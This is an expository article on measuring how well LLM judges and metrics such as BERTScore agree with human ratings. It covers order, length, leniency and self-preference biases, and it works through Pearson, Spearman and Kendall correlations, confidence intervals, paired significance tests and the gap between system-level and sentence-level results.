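GPT-5.2 was 31 points better than GPT-4o-mini at recognising correct solutions when the prompt had no reference answer. Adding the reference answer cut the gap to less than three points, because the weaker model no longer had to work out the answer itself.

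Generally capable models did not always judge other long texts well. GPT-5.2 was the best unaided judge of worked solutions, but had one of the lowest averages. Its rankings of scientific surveys by content had a Spearman's rho of -0.07 with the experts' rankings, and -0.34 when it had a rubric. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning, which makes the model work through a problem at length before answering, lowered its average accuracy under all three conditions in the table.

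Some of the average accuracies are below 50%, which doesn't necessarily mean that the judge did worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues counted equal scores for two reports as an error unless the experts had also tied them, and they counted refusals and overlong prompts as errors too. How well a judge appears to do also depends on the measure. Qwen3-32B with reasoning off and a rubric had the highest average rank correlation in the study, 0.565, but an average accuracy of only 55.2%.

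### Order, length and leniency

In pairwise comparison, the order of the two outputs can change which one the judge prefers. Chen and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times, and therefore a different text each time. On creative writing, this happened in 10.6% of pairs for Kimi-K2.6, 62.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. On medical reviews, the rates ranged from 21.1% to 55.6%.

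A more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate. If a judge picks the same position in both orders, it is right once and wrong once, so its accuracy on those pairs is exactly 50%. Assuming the judges declared no ties, DeepSeek-V4-Flash must have been right about 72% of the time when its verdict stayed the same after the swap, compared with about 57% for Kimi-K2.6, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave far fewer such verdicts.

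If the order is random, this bias acts like noise and lowers agreement with people. If a developer always puts the new model first, the bias consistently favours one side and can badly distort the new model's win rate. Judges that score one output at a time don't have this problem.

Length can mislead a judge in either format. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The output is about 12,000 tokens long, but only a few sentences address the uncertain orientation, which was the point of the question. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

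A preference for long answers isn't always a bias, because longer answers are sometimes better. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to longer outputs, but the association practically disappeared once they took the human ratings into account. In LongJudgeBench, judges' accuracy generally fell on longer worked solutions and surveys, but not on longer creative writing. A judge's preference for length can raise its correlation with human ratings if people share that preference, but lowers the correlation when the judge rewards length that people regard as padding.

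A judge can score more leniently than people do and still correlate perfectly with them. Suppose people rate four outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Pearson's r and Spearman's rho are both 1, but if the pass mark is 4, people would pass one output and the judge would pass two.

The catalyst example suggests leniency as well as a bias towards long answers. So does another example, in which Qwen3-Max confused two similarly named ways of streaming data and gave an answer 8.85, while people gave it 5.37. Chen and colleagues picked both cases to illustrate failures, so the gaps of more than three points are weak evidence of the typical difference. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, judges' average scores for the nine models were mostly between 0.90 and 1.0, but the human ratings were high too.

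Extreme leniency lowers a judge's correlation with human ratings, because scores cluster at the top of the scale and no longer separate good outputs from very good ones. Leniency that varies between groups is harder to detect. *LLM Evaluators are Biased across Languages* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found that high accuracy in pairwise comparisons did not guarantee language-neutral scores. A judge could rank answers correctly within each language and still score one language more generously, which would matter if a developer applied the same pass mark to all languages.

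### Self-preference

Judges sometimes favour their own outputs. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that G-Eval with GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than summaries by professional writers, even when human raters preferred the writers' summaries. The raters barely agreed with one another on these comparisons (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), so the finding is weak evidence of bias.

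A judge's high marks for its own work may also be deserved. *Play Favorites* separates bias from quality with a regression, a statistical model that predicts the judge's score from several other quantities at once. In simplified form:

judge's score = a + b × human score + g × own + f × family + error

"Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the output and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if another model from the same developer's series wrote it. The constant a allows for a judge that is generally strict or lenient, and b measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ratings. The self-preference, g, is the extra credit a judge gives its own output over an equally good one by an unrelated model. The full regression also has a constant for each aspect.

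In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' illustration, b is 0.8, g is 0.25 and a is 0. If people give 0.5 to both an output from the judge and an output from another model, the judge gives its own output 0.65 and the other 0.40. Comparing the judge's average scores for the two models could miss this bias if the judge's own outputs were worse, because the extra credit would offset the difference in quality.

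One study used nine models to judge 5,364 outputs that the same models had written in response to 596 prompts. Three people also rated every output. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own outputs down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families. These effects were small, but the self-preference was comparable to the gap of about 0.02 between two of the best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

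The regression relies on the human ratings to measure quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that where the ratings are noisy, g may include some real differences in quality between models. They got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with scores from unrelated LLM judges, although those judges might share some of the same preferences. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) recommends tasks with a single correct answer, such as mathematics, because two quite different summaries can both be defensible.

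Even with a correct answer key, self-preference is hard to measure, because a judge that gets a question wrong may choose its own wrong answer only because it can't identify the right one. To account for this, Roytburg and colleagues measured how much more often each judge chose its own inferior answers than similarly inferior answers by other models. When they repeated four earlier studies with this comparison, about half of the apparent cases of self-preference were no longer statistically significant.

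The correction can also reverse a trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the smallest Qwen2.5 model gave its own inferior answers an average 49.8% probability of being better, while the 32-billion-parameter version gave its own 22.3%, so the larger model looks less biased before the correction. But the larger model favoured its own inferior answers over other models' by 11.9 percentage points, while the smallest model, which was mostly guessing, treated both the same way. These results cover one family of models on one dataset, and other LLMs decided which answers were inferior, so the pattern may not hold generally.

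Self-preference varies widely among newer judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports scores of 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, 0.024 for DeepSeek-V3-0324 and -0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where 0 means no bias and a negative value means the judge favours other models. It finds no significant correlation between self-preference and the quality of a model's own answers.

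When a test includes several models, a judge that adds a bonus to one model's scores tends to correlate less well with human ratings. A small bonus may hardly change the correlation over thousands of outputs, even if it reverses the order of the top two models. If all the outputs come from one model, a constant bonus doesn't change the correlation.

### Changes to the prompt and variation between runs

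The prompt can greatly affect a judge's accuracy. On a set of Chinese research reports, adding a rubric raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 38% to 69%. When GPT-5.2 judged scientific surveys, rubrics raised its accuracy on structure from 42% to 72% but lowered it on content from 33% to 20%. Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025) report in *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT* that GPT judges came closer to human ratings of summaries when the prompt named the measurable features that the human ratings followed.

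These changes all gave the judge new information, so they don't show how much rewording the prompt alone would matter. A rewording that changed how the judge ranks the outputs could raise or lower the correlation, so a correlation measured with one prompt may not hold for another. Even a rewording that only made the judge more lenient could mean that this month's scores are no longer comparable with last month's.

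Scores can also differ between runs of the same prompt, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. In the earlier example, the judge gives scores of 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so two independent runs would return the same score only 38% of the time (0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3²). Averaging 20 independent runs reduces the standard deviation from 0.7 points to 0.16.

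This random variation lowers a judge's correlation with human ratings. Averaging several runs recovers some of the loss but takes more computation. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to 0 makes repeated runs much more alike. Chen and colleagues used this setting throughout LongJudgeBench, so their results don't show how much the judges would vary at higher temperatures. For a judge that returns a single number, a temperature of 0 also brings back the ties that G-Eval's weighting was meant to break.

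## What Pearson and Spearman coefficients measure

The correlations quoted so far come from three formulas. Pearson's r is high when a scorer's numbers, plotted against the human ratings, fall close to a rising straight line. Spearman's rho is high when the scorer puts the outputs in the same order as people do, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores. Kendall's tau also depends only on order, but it counts the pairs of outputs that the scorer and people rank the same way and the pairs they rank in opposite ways.

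### The formulas

Suppose each of n outputs has a human rating x and an automatic score y, and the averages are x̄ and ȳ. Then:

r = Σ(xᵢ - x̄)(yᵢ - ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ - x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ - ȳ)²]

A product in the numerator is positive when the rating and the score are both above or both below their averages, and negative when they fall on opposite sides. Dividing by the square root keeps r between -1 and 1, whatever scales the ratings and scores use. If a scorer gives every output the same score, the denominator is 0 and r is undefined.

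To get rho, replace every rating and score by its rank and apply the same formula. Tied outputs share the average of the ranks they occupy, so two outputs tied for the lowest place each get 1.5. Many texts give a shortcut, in which dᵢ is the difference between an output's two ranks:

rho = 1 - 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² - 1)]

The shortcut formula for Spearman's coefficient is exact only when there are no tied ranks. *Hydrochemistry and environmental isotope signatures*, a groundwater study discussed below, gives both formulas and uses the longer one when ranks are tied.

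For tau, take every pair of outputs and count the pairs that the two sets of scores put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D). Sai and colleagues divide C - D by the total number of pairs. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, use a version called tau-b, which adjusts for ties:

tau-b = (C - D) / √[(C + D + Tₓ)(C + D + Tᵧ)]

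Here Tₓ is the number of pairs tied only in the human ratings and Tᵧ the number tied only in the automatic scores. Tau is the easiest of the three coefficients to interpret. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* explains that, without ties, a tau of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs are in the same order and 20% are reversed.

### Eight answers and two scorers

The scores in this table are invented. Ranks run from the lowest score to the highest.

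| Answer | Human | Judge | BERTScore | Human rank | Judge rank | BERTScore rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.84 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.88 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.83 | 5.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.87 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 0.86 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 0.89 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8 |

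The human ratings average 3.125 and the judge's scores 3.25. Answer 1 is 2.125 below the first average and 2.25 below the second, so it adds 2.125 × 2.25 = 4.78 to the numerator. All eight products add up to 15.75. The squared deviations add up to 18.875 for the human ratings and 15.5 for the judge, which gives:

r (judge) = 15.75 / √(18.875 × 15.5) = 15.75 / 17.10 = 0.92

BERTScore averages 0.86. Its products with the human deviations add up to 0.09 and its own squared deviations to 0.0028:

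r (BERTScore) = 0.09 / √(18.875 × 0.0028) = 0.09 / 0.230 = 0.39

For rho, the average rank is 4.5 in every column. The same steps give:

rho (judge) = 37.5 / √(40.5 × 40.5) = 0.93

rho (BERTScore) = 17 / √(40.5 × 41.5) = 0.41

The shortcut would have given BERTScore 0.43, a small error that grows with the number of ties.

The eight answers form 28 pairs. The judge's scores put 22 pairs in the same order as the human ratings and reverse one (answers 4 and 5), and the other five involve a tie. BERTScore matches the human order on 16 pairs and reverses it on eight, with four ties. Tau-b is 0.84 for the judge and 0.31 for BERTScore. Both are lower than the matching rho, as is usual for tau, so a tau of 0.4 in one paper does not necessarily mean weaker agreement than a rho of 0.5 in another.

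Dividing by all 28 pairs instead would lower the judge's tau from 0.84 to 0.75 but BERTScore's only from 0.31 to 0.29. The choice of divisor matters because LLM judges produce many more ties than BERTScore. Across the datasets that Gao and colleagues collected, 45% of pairs tied when GPT-4 Turbo gave each output one score from 1 to 5, compared with 1% for BERTScore. A comparison based on tau should therefore state which version it uses.

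### When r and rho differ

In the table, r and rho are nearly equal for both scorers. A curved relationship is one common reason for them to differ. Suppose a lenient judge scores from 0 to 100 and gives 20, 80, 90, 95 and 98 to answers that people rate 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge puts the answers in the same order as people do, so rho is 1. But r is only 0.84, because the judge's scores rise steeply at first and then level off.

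A single extreme score can also make the two coefficients differ. Answer 5 has the lowest BERTScore in the table, at 0.83. If it had scored 0.60, perhaps because of unusual formatting, the ranks would not change and Spearman's rho would still be 0.41, but Pearson's r would fall from 0.39 to -0.10.

An outlier can also make a scorer look better than it is. Suppose five outputs have average human ratings of 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4 and automatic scores of 0.87, 0.85, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.86. Pearson's r and Spearman's rho are both -0.30. Adding a sixth, broken output with a rating of 1 and a score of 0.60 raises r to 0.98 but rho only to 0.26. The scorer gives the broken output the lowest score but ranks the other five poorly. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which one outlying translation system distorted Pearson correlations in this way.

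Rho isn't necessarily fairer in that case. The five good outputs differ by at most 0.4 points, and people might order them differently on another day. Sai and colleagues point out that rank coefficients penalise a metric heavily for misordering outputs that are almost equally good. They say this is why the organisers of an annual contest for translation metrics switched in 2014 to Pearson's r for comparing whole systems. For single translations, the organisers used a variant of tau that ignored pairs whose human scores were less than 25 points apart on a 100-point scale.

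Tied ratings change the distances between ranks, which affects rho. Suppose people rate 100 answers and give 70 of them a 5, 20 a 4 and 10 a 3. The average ranks of these groups are 65.5, 20.5 and 5.5, so the step from 4 to 5 spans 45 ranks and the step from 3 to 4 only 15. Rho then depends mostly on whether the scorer can separate the 5s from the other answers, while r treats the two steps as equal. Ties also limit how high rho can go. A scorer that gave all 100 answers different scores, and never placed a lower-rated answer above a higher-rated one, would reach a rho of only about 0.8.

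Many ratings often have the same value. Gao and colleagues report that the experts' fluency ratings in SummEval are tied in 53% of pairs, and their consistency ratings in 67%.

When Spearman's rho is well above Pearson's r, the scorer probably ranks outputs well but its scores follow a curve rather than a straight line against human ratings, or it has given a few extreme scores. When r is well above rho, a few very good or very bad outputs may be producing most of the correlation, or many outputs may be too close in quality to rank reliably. Papers report both coefficients partly because a large gap is a reason to check the scatterplot. A small gap doesn't rule out a problem, since one extreme output can sometimes raise both coefficients.

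The choice of coefficient can depend on the purpose of the test and the type of rating. *BenGER* includes ranks because its users want to rank legal systems. Spiliopoulou and colleagues chose a version of rho that corrects for ties because their ratings are ordinal, meaning the labels have an order but no fixed distance between them. The gap between "some is faithful" and "most is faithful" may not equal the gap between "most" and "all", so a straight line through numbers assigned to those labels has no clear meaning.

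*On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) recommends Pearson's r for three reasons taken from research on translation: r is more sensitive, its values are easier to compare across test settings, and researchers can test whether two values differ. The second reason seems doubtful, because r depends on which outputs are tested. The third is also weak, because researchers can test whether two rank correlations differ too.

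There is better evidence for using Pearson's r than Spearman's rho. Gao and colleagues tested 32 metrics on 30 sets of ratings, and repeatedly split each set in half to see whether both halves ranked the metrics alike. When they pooled all the outputs, the average agreement between the halves was 0.774 with Pearson's r, 0.770 with Spearman's rho and 0.753 with Kendall's tau. Pearson's r also distinguished between pairs of metrics slightly more often. But these differences are small, and a coefficient can rank metrics consistently while measuring the wrong thing.

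### Correlation and agreement

Uniform leniency doesn't lower a correlation. Adding 1 to every judge score in the table leaves r and rho at 0.92 and 0.93, but reduces the number of exact matches with the human ratings from five to one. The other seven scores are now higher than the human ratings, and two of them are 6 on a scale that ends at 5.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores move together, even if the scores themselves don't agree. *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* makes the same distinction between correlation and agreement for laboratory measurements, and warns that a high correlation doesn't make two methods interchangeable. A developer can ignore a constant error when ranking models, but not when reporting an average score.

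*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* therefore reports two more quantities for its judges. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the difference between judge and human, and signed bias is the average difference with its sign kept:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ|judgeᵢ - humanᵢ|

bias = (1/n) × Σ(judgeᵢ - humanᵢ)

The original judge has an MAE of 0.375 and a bias of 0.125, so its scores are usually close to the human ratings and only slightly too high on average. Adding 1 to every judge score raises both figures to 1.125. Signed bias alone can miss large errors, because a judge that scores half the answers two points too high and the rest two points too low has a bias of 0.

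Medical researchers often add limits of agreement, a range expected to contain about 95% of the differences between two measurements. *Automated Analysis vs. Expert Reading in Nuclear Cardiology* uses them alongside Spearman correlations to compare software for reading heart scans with an expert. The limits are the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which gives -1.1 to 1.4 for the original judge. A developer can see from this range that a single score could easily be a point too high or too low, which an r of 0.92 doesn't show.

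None of these figures fully shows whether a judge correctly decides if an output meets a pass mark. *BenGER* also measures agreement on passing and failing with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses r as a first step, then tests agreement separately.

Readers can't always make such checks from published results. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists nine commonly reported measures, from raw agreement to rho. It found an agreement rate in 13 of the studies it examined, but kappa in only 10.

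### What counts as a strong correlation

BERTScore's r of 0.39 in the table could be called weak, moderate or fair, depending on the scale. *Judge's Verdict* calls values from 0.30 to 0.59 moderate and values of 0.80 or above very strong. On the scale in *Hydrochemistry and environmental isotope signatures (δ18O and δ2H) in the crystalline basement*, 0.39 is weak and 0.41 is moderate. In *Convergent validity of 12-item World Health Organization Disability Assessment Schedule (WHODAS 2.0)*, a study of people with neck pain, 0.39 is moderate and 0.41 is strong. By that scale, BERTScore's r would be moderate and its rho of 0.41 would be strong, although both come from the same eight answers and differ by only 0.02.

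These cut-offs are conventions. The neck-pain study acknowledges that no thresholds are commonly recommended and that it chose its scale partly for having more levels. *Concurrent and Convergent Validity of the Simple Lifestyle Indicator Questionnaire* describes a scheme based on previously reported results, in which anything above 0.3 falls in the top third. That may be a sensible comparison for a lifestyle questionnaire, but it doesn't show whether a scorer is good enough to replace a human rater.

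People's intuitions also differ about how large a correlation must be before two variables seem related. In *Exploring perceptions of meaningfulness in visual representations of bivariate relationships*, people looked at scatterplots and said whether the two variables were related. Among 140 people without statistical training, the correlation at which they began to say yes ranged from 0.08 to 0.52. The range was almost as wide among 53 people with training, from 0.12 to 0.52.

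The square of r gives the share of the variance in the human ratings that a straight-line prediction from the automatic scores accounts for. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the table, the share is 85% for the judge (0.92²) and 15% for BERTScore (0.39²).

r² does not measure the share of correct judgements, though people sometimes read it that way. It was 85% both before and after the extra point, while the judge matched five of the eight ratings (63%) before and only one after. Measuring improvement by variance also makes modest gains look larger than they are in rating points. Compared with giving every answer the average rating, predicting the human ratings with the best straight line would reduce the typical error by only about 8% using BERTScore and by about 61% using the judge's scores.

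### How little eight answers settle

A different set of eight answers would have given different correlations. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the correlation in the whole population of answers.

The usual method is Fisher's transformation, which converts r to a number z whose sampling error is roughly symmetrical:

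z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 - r)]

The interval for z is z ± 1.96 / √(n - 3). Applying r = (e²ᶻ - 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1) to each end gives the interval for r. With eight answers, the margin for z is 1.96 / √5, or 0.877. BERTScore's z is 0.414, so its interval for z runs from -0.463 to 1.290, and its interval for r runs from -0.43 to 0.86. The judge's z is 1.594, which gives an interval for r from 0.62 to 0.99.

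The judge's scores clearly track the human ratings to some extent, but BERTScore could be nearly as good as a strong judge, useless, or somewhat misleading. Its r depends heavily on single answers, rising from 0.39 to 0.67 without answer 5 and falling to 0.16 without answer 8. If BERTScore had the same r on 100 answers, its confidence interval would narrow to 0.21 to 0.55.

Comparisons of whole systems often have even fewer data points. Wei advises including at least five systems, but with five, r must exceed 0.88 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level.

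Fisher's method assumes that both sets of scores are normally distributed, which whole numbers from 1 to 5 can't be. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) compared Fisher's method with bootstrapping in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*. Bootstrapping recalculates the correlation on thousands of new samples, each the same size as the original data and drawn from it with repeats allowed. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

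Deutsch and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals for correlations using half the systems and articles in three datasets, then checked whether each interval contained the correlation in the other half. For one summary metric's system-level correlations, Fisher's intervals contained it 72% to 87% of the time. Bootstrapping both systems and articles raised the range to 82% to 98%. Fisher's method may be better than its figures suggest, because the correlation in the other half is itself an estimate, and a correct 95% interval would be expected to contain it only about 83% of the time.

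The intervals were wide for every metric examined. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) also found wide intervals for summary metrics, which narrowed with larger samples.

### Comparing two scorers on the same outputs

The intervals for the judge and BERTScore overlap between 0.62 and 0.86, but this doesn't mean that their correlations could easily be equal. The judge's r is significantly above zero (p is about 0.001) and BERTScore's isn't (p is about 0.34), but this doesn't prove that the correlations differ. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, describe inferring a difference this way as a common fallacy.

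*Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* (García‐Pérez, 2024) discusses a study that correlated 73 programming students' grades with the ratio of two finger lengths. The correlation was -0.22 for the right hand, which was significant, and -0.13 for the left, which wasn't. A direct test of the difference between the two correlations gave a p-value of 0.46, so the study had no good evidence that they differed.

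The judge and BERTScore need a paired test because they scored the same answers against the same human ratings. An unusual answer or a careless rating can affect both correlations at once, and such shared errors partly cancel when one correlation is subtracted from the other. The Williams test allows for this by including the correlation between the two scorers. If a is the judge's r with people, b is BERTScore's and c is the correlation between the judge and BERTScore, then:

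t = (a - b) × √[(n - 1)(1 + c)] / √[2K(n - 1)/(n - 3) + (a + b)²(1 - c)³/4]

K = 1 - a² - b² - c² + 2abc

In the table, c is 0.58, so t is 3.43 with n - 3 = 5 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is about 0.02. A test that wrongly treated the correlations as coming from two separate sets of eight answers would give a p-value of about 0.06.

The result favours the judge, but a developer shouldn't rely on it much. García‐Pérez simulated ten tests of this kind, using samples of at least 20 cases. The Williams test was one of five that were dependable when the data were normally distributed, but it gave far too many false positives with some other distributions. Here there are only eight ratings, and because they are whole numbers, they aren't normally distributed.

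A paired bootstrap doesn't assume normality. It resamples whole answers, keeping each answer's human rating, judge score and BERTScore together, and recalculates the difference between the two correlations each time. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the scorers probably do differ. *Comparison of Reachable Workspace Capacity to Real-World Arm Use Performance*, a study of stroke patients, uses this method with 10,000 resamples for Spearman correlations and also runs the Williams test on ranks. On the ranks in the table, the Williams test gives a t of 3.48, almost the same as before. With only eight answers, however, bootstrap intervals can be unreliable.

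Deutsch and colleagues preferred a permutation test. They put both metrics on the same scale, swapped each summary's two scores at random, and counted how often the shuffled data gave a larger difference than the real data. In their simulations, this test detected real differences more often than the Williams test. Only BERTScore and QAEval, a metric based on answering questions about the summary, significantly outperformed ROUGE in several of the settings.

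Whether a small difference between two metrics' correlations with human judgements is statistically significant can depend on how strongly the metrics correlate with each other. Sai and colleagues give the example of two metrics whose correlations with 500 human judgements are 0.70 and 0.72. The Williams test gives a p-value of about 0.46 if the metrics correlate with each other at 0.50, and about 0.01 if they correlate at 0.97. García‐Pérez notes that papers rarely report the correlation between metrics, so readers usually can't run the test.

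## Why the same scorer gets different coefficients in different studies

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on WMT18, a set of translations and human ratings from a 2018 translation contest. For translations into English, Pearson's r between the systems' average BERTScores and their average human ratings was between 0.988 and 0.999 for six of the seven source languages. On single sentences, Kendall's tau ranged from only 0.264 to 0.550. The system-level result suggests that BERTScore could almost replace human raters, while the sentence-level result suggests that it makes many mistakes.

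This gap exists mainly because the first result compares averages over many sentences. Switching from r to tau explains only a small part of it. With normally distributed scores, an r of 0.99 corresponds to a tau of about 0.91. A tau of 0.264 means that BERTScore put about 63% of pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Averaging removes noise but not bias

Suppose a sentence's human rating is its system's true quality plus a deviation that changes from sentence to sentence. Suppose the automatic score works the same way, with deviations of the same size that are unrelated to the human ones. If s² is the variance of quality between systems, e² the variance of the deviations and n the number of sentences averaged for each system, then:

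r = s² / (s² + e²/n)

If e is three times s, r is 0.10 for single sentences, 0.92 for averages over 100 sentences, and 0.997 for averages over 2,998 sentences, the number in the WMT18 English–German test set. The scorer is equally poor at judging a single sentence in all three cases.

Averaging does not remove bias, meaning error that consistently favours one system. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) estimated how much of a metric's error is bias. For 1,324 pairs of systems translating into English, they checked whether each metric picked the system that people had rated higher. BERTScore picked the wrong one in 10.2% of pairs, and 8.6 percentage points of this would remain with unlimited sentences and ratings. On 136 pairs of summarisation systems from SummEval, it was wrong in 33.0% of pairs, and practically all of that error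 was bias, which testing on more articles would not have reduced.

Low noise can still make a metric useful. On the translation data, Wei and Jia estimate that BERTScore compared two systems about as accurately as a human evaluation with 600 judgements per system. Their analysis assumes that the human judgements are unbiased, which is doubtful because some came from crowd workers.

### Three levels of correlation

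Suppose N systems each respond to M prompts. System i's output for prompt j has a human rating xᵢⱼ and an automatic score yᵢⱼ, and c stands for any of the three coefficients, r, rho or tau. Researchers can then calculate:

within-prompt correlation = (1/M) × Σⱼ cⱼ, where cⱼ compares xᵢⱼ with yᵢⱼ across the N systems for prompt j

pooled correlation = c(xᵢⱼ, yᵢⱼ) across all N × M outputs together

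system-level correlation = c(x̄ᵢ, ȳᵢ) across the N systems, where x̄ᵢ and ȳᵢ are system i's averages over the M prompts

The results can point in opposite directions. In this invented example, three systems answer an easy question and a hard one.

| System | Easy: human | Easy: scorer | Hard: human | Hard: scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

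The scorer ranks the three answers in the reverse of the human order on both questions, so the within-prompt correlation is -1. It also reverses the order of the systems' averages, so the system-level correlation is -1. But the pooled Pearson's r is 0.58, because both people and the scorer give higher marks on the easy question.

Real results also differ by level. In *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023), Gao, Ruan and colleagues used a March 2023 version of ChatGPT as an LLM judge of the SummEval summaries and calculated Spearman's rho at all three levels.

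| Scorer and aspect | Within-prompt | Pooled | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, consistency | 0.153 | 0.137 | 0.744 |
| BERTScore, consistency | 0.105 | 0.118 | -0.077 |
| ChatGPT, consistency | 0.435 | 0.425 | 0.833 |
| ROUGE-1, coherence | 0.167 | 0.184 | 0.506 |
| BERTScore, coherence | 0.284 | 0.317 | 0.477 |
| ChatGPT, coherence | 0.561 | 0.557 | 0.832 |

ROUGE-1 ranked systems fairly well for consistency, but its score for a single summary poorly indicated whether the article supported that summary. ROUGE-1 doesn't use the article, so it may have ranked the systems well only because those that made more factual errors also shared fewer words with the references. For coherence, BERTScore was better than ROUGE-1 at the first two levels and slightly worse at the third, so researchers could accurately report either metric as better, depending on the level they used.

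A developer choosing between models needs the system-level correlation. Someone picking the best of several answers to the same prompt needs the within-prompt correlation. The pooled correlation is relevant to a developer who applies one threshold to outputs from many prompts, for instance to send low-scoring answers to a human reviewer, but it partly reflects how well the scores separate easy prompts from hard ones. To trust an individual score, a user also needs to know the size of the scorer's errors, which none of the three correlations measures.

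Even a high system-level correlation doesn't guarantee that a scorer will rank the best system first. Zhang and colleagues created 10,000 artificial "hybrid" systems for each language pair by choosing each sentence's translation at random from one of the real systems. They repeatedly drew 100 hybrids and checked whether BERTScore and human ratings ranked the same one first. For German to English, r across the hybrids was 0.998 and the top hybrid matched 82.4% of the time. For Czech to English, r was still 0.978, but the top hybrid matched only 17.5% of the time. Picking a hybrid at random would match 1% of the time. Many of the leading hybrids were probably almost equally good, so some of the mismatches would have mattered little.

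Changing a judge's prompt can affect within-prompt and system-level correlations very differently. When Gao, Ruan and colleagues added definitions of the four aspects and step-by-step instructions, ChatGPT's within-prompt rho for consistency fell from 0.435 to 0.338, but its system-level rho fell from 0.833 to -0.149. The system-level figures for the other three aspects also dropped sharply. Gao, Ruan and colleagues don't explain these drops. The longer prompt may have made ChatGPT slightly more generous to some systems' style of writing. A small, consistent bias would hardly show among the noisy scores for one article, but it could reorder systems with similar averages.

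### A handful of systems

Turkish was the exception among BERTScore's results for translation into English, and it had only five systems. BERTScore's F1 had an r of 0.499, its recall 0.054 and its precision 0.791, while F1 with idf weighting had 0.826. Fisher's 95% interval for an r of 0.499 over five systems runs from -0.69 to 0.96, so all these versions could be equally good. The higher r with idf weighting is therefore weak evidence that rare words matter especially in translations from Turkish.

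Across the 10,000 hybrid systems for Turkish, plain F1 had an r of 0.760 and the idf version only 0.453, which reverses their order. The large number of hybrids doesn't settle which version correlates better either, because they all reuse translations from the same five systems.

*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) shows that replacing one system in the sample can reverse the correlation. Among the German–English translation systems of 2019, the correlation between BLEU and human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and -1 for those ranked first to fourth.

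*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* has the same weakness. The study used 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Five models each wrote one sentence on what the speaker meant in each excerpt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the sentences. People rated 60 of the sentences, 12 from each model. Across the five models, the judge's coherence score correlated with the human ratings of accuracy at rho = 0.63 (p = 0.25) and with the ratings of nuance at rho = 0.67 (p = 0.22).

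The coherence score was nearly constant. It was at its maximum for 59 of the 60 sentences that people had rated, and its averages for four of the models were between 4.994 and 5 on a 5-point scale. The correlations therefore depend partly on differences of a few thousandths of a point.

The study also reports two significant results. The judge's scores for faithfulness and correctness each correlated with the human ratings of coherence at a rho of 0.90 and a p-value of 0.04. These count as one result, because the two scores rank the five models in the same order. The p-value also seems too low. There are 120 ways to rank five models, and ten of them give a rho of at least 0.9 or at most -0.9, so an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.08. The study tested 20 such correlations, and chance alone would make about one of them significant at the 5% level on average.

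### Range restriction and outliers

Range restriction is the lowering of a correlation when the items tested differ little in quality. The scorer's errors stay the same size, but there is less real variation for it to detect. Let u be the spread (standard deviation) of the human ratings in the narrower set, divided by their spread in the original set. If the relationship is a straight line and the scorer's errors are equally large all along it, then:

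r(new) = u × r / √(1 - r² + u² × r²)

With an r of 0.8 and half the original spread:

r(new) = 0.5 × 0.8 / √(1 - 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.64) = 0.4 / 0.72 = 0.55

Doubling the spread instead would raise r to 0.94. A developer could therefore increase a scorer's published correlation just by adding some very bad outputs to the test.

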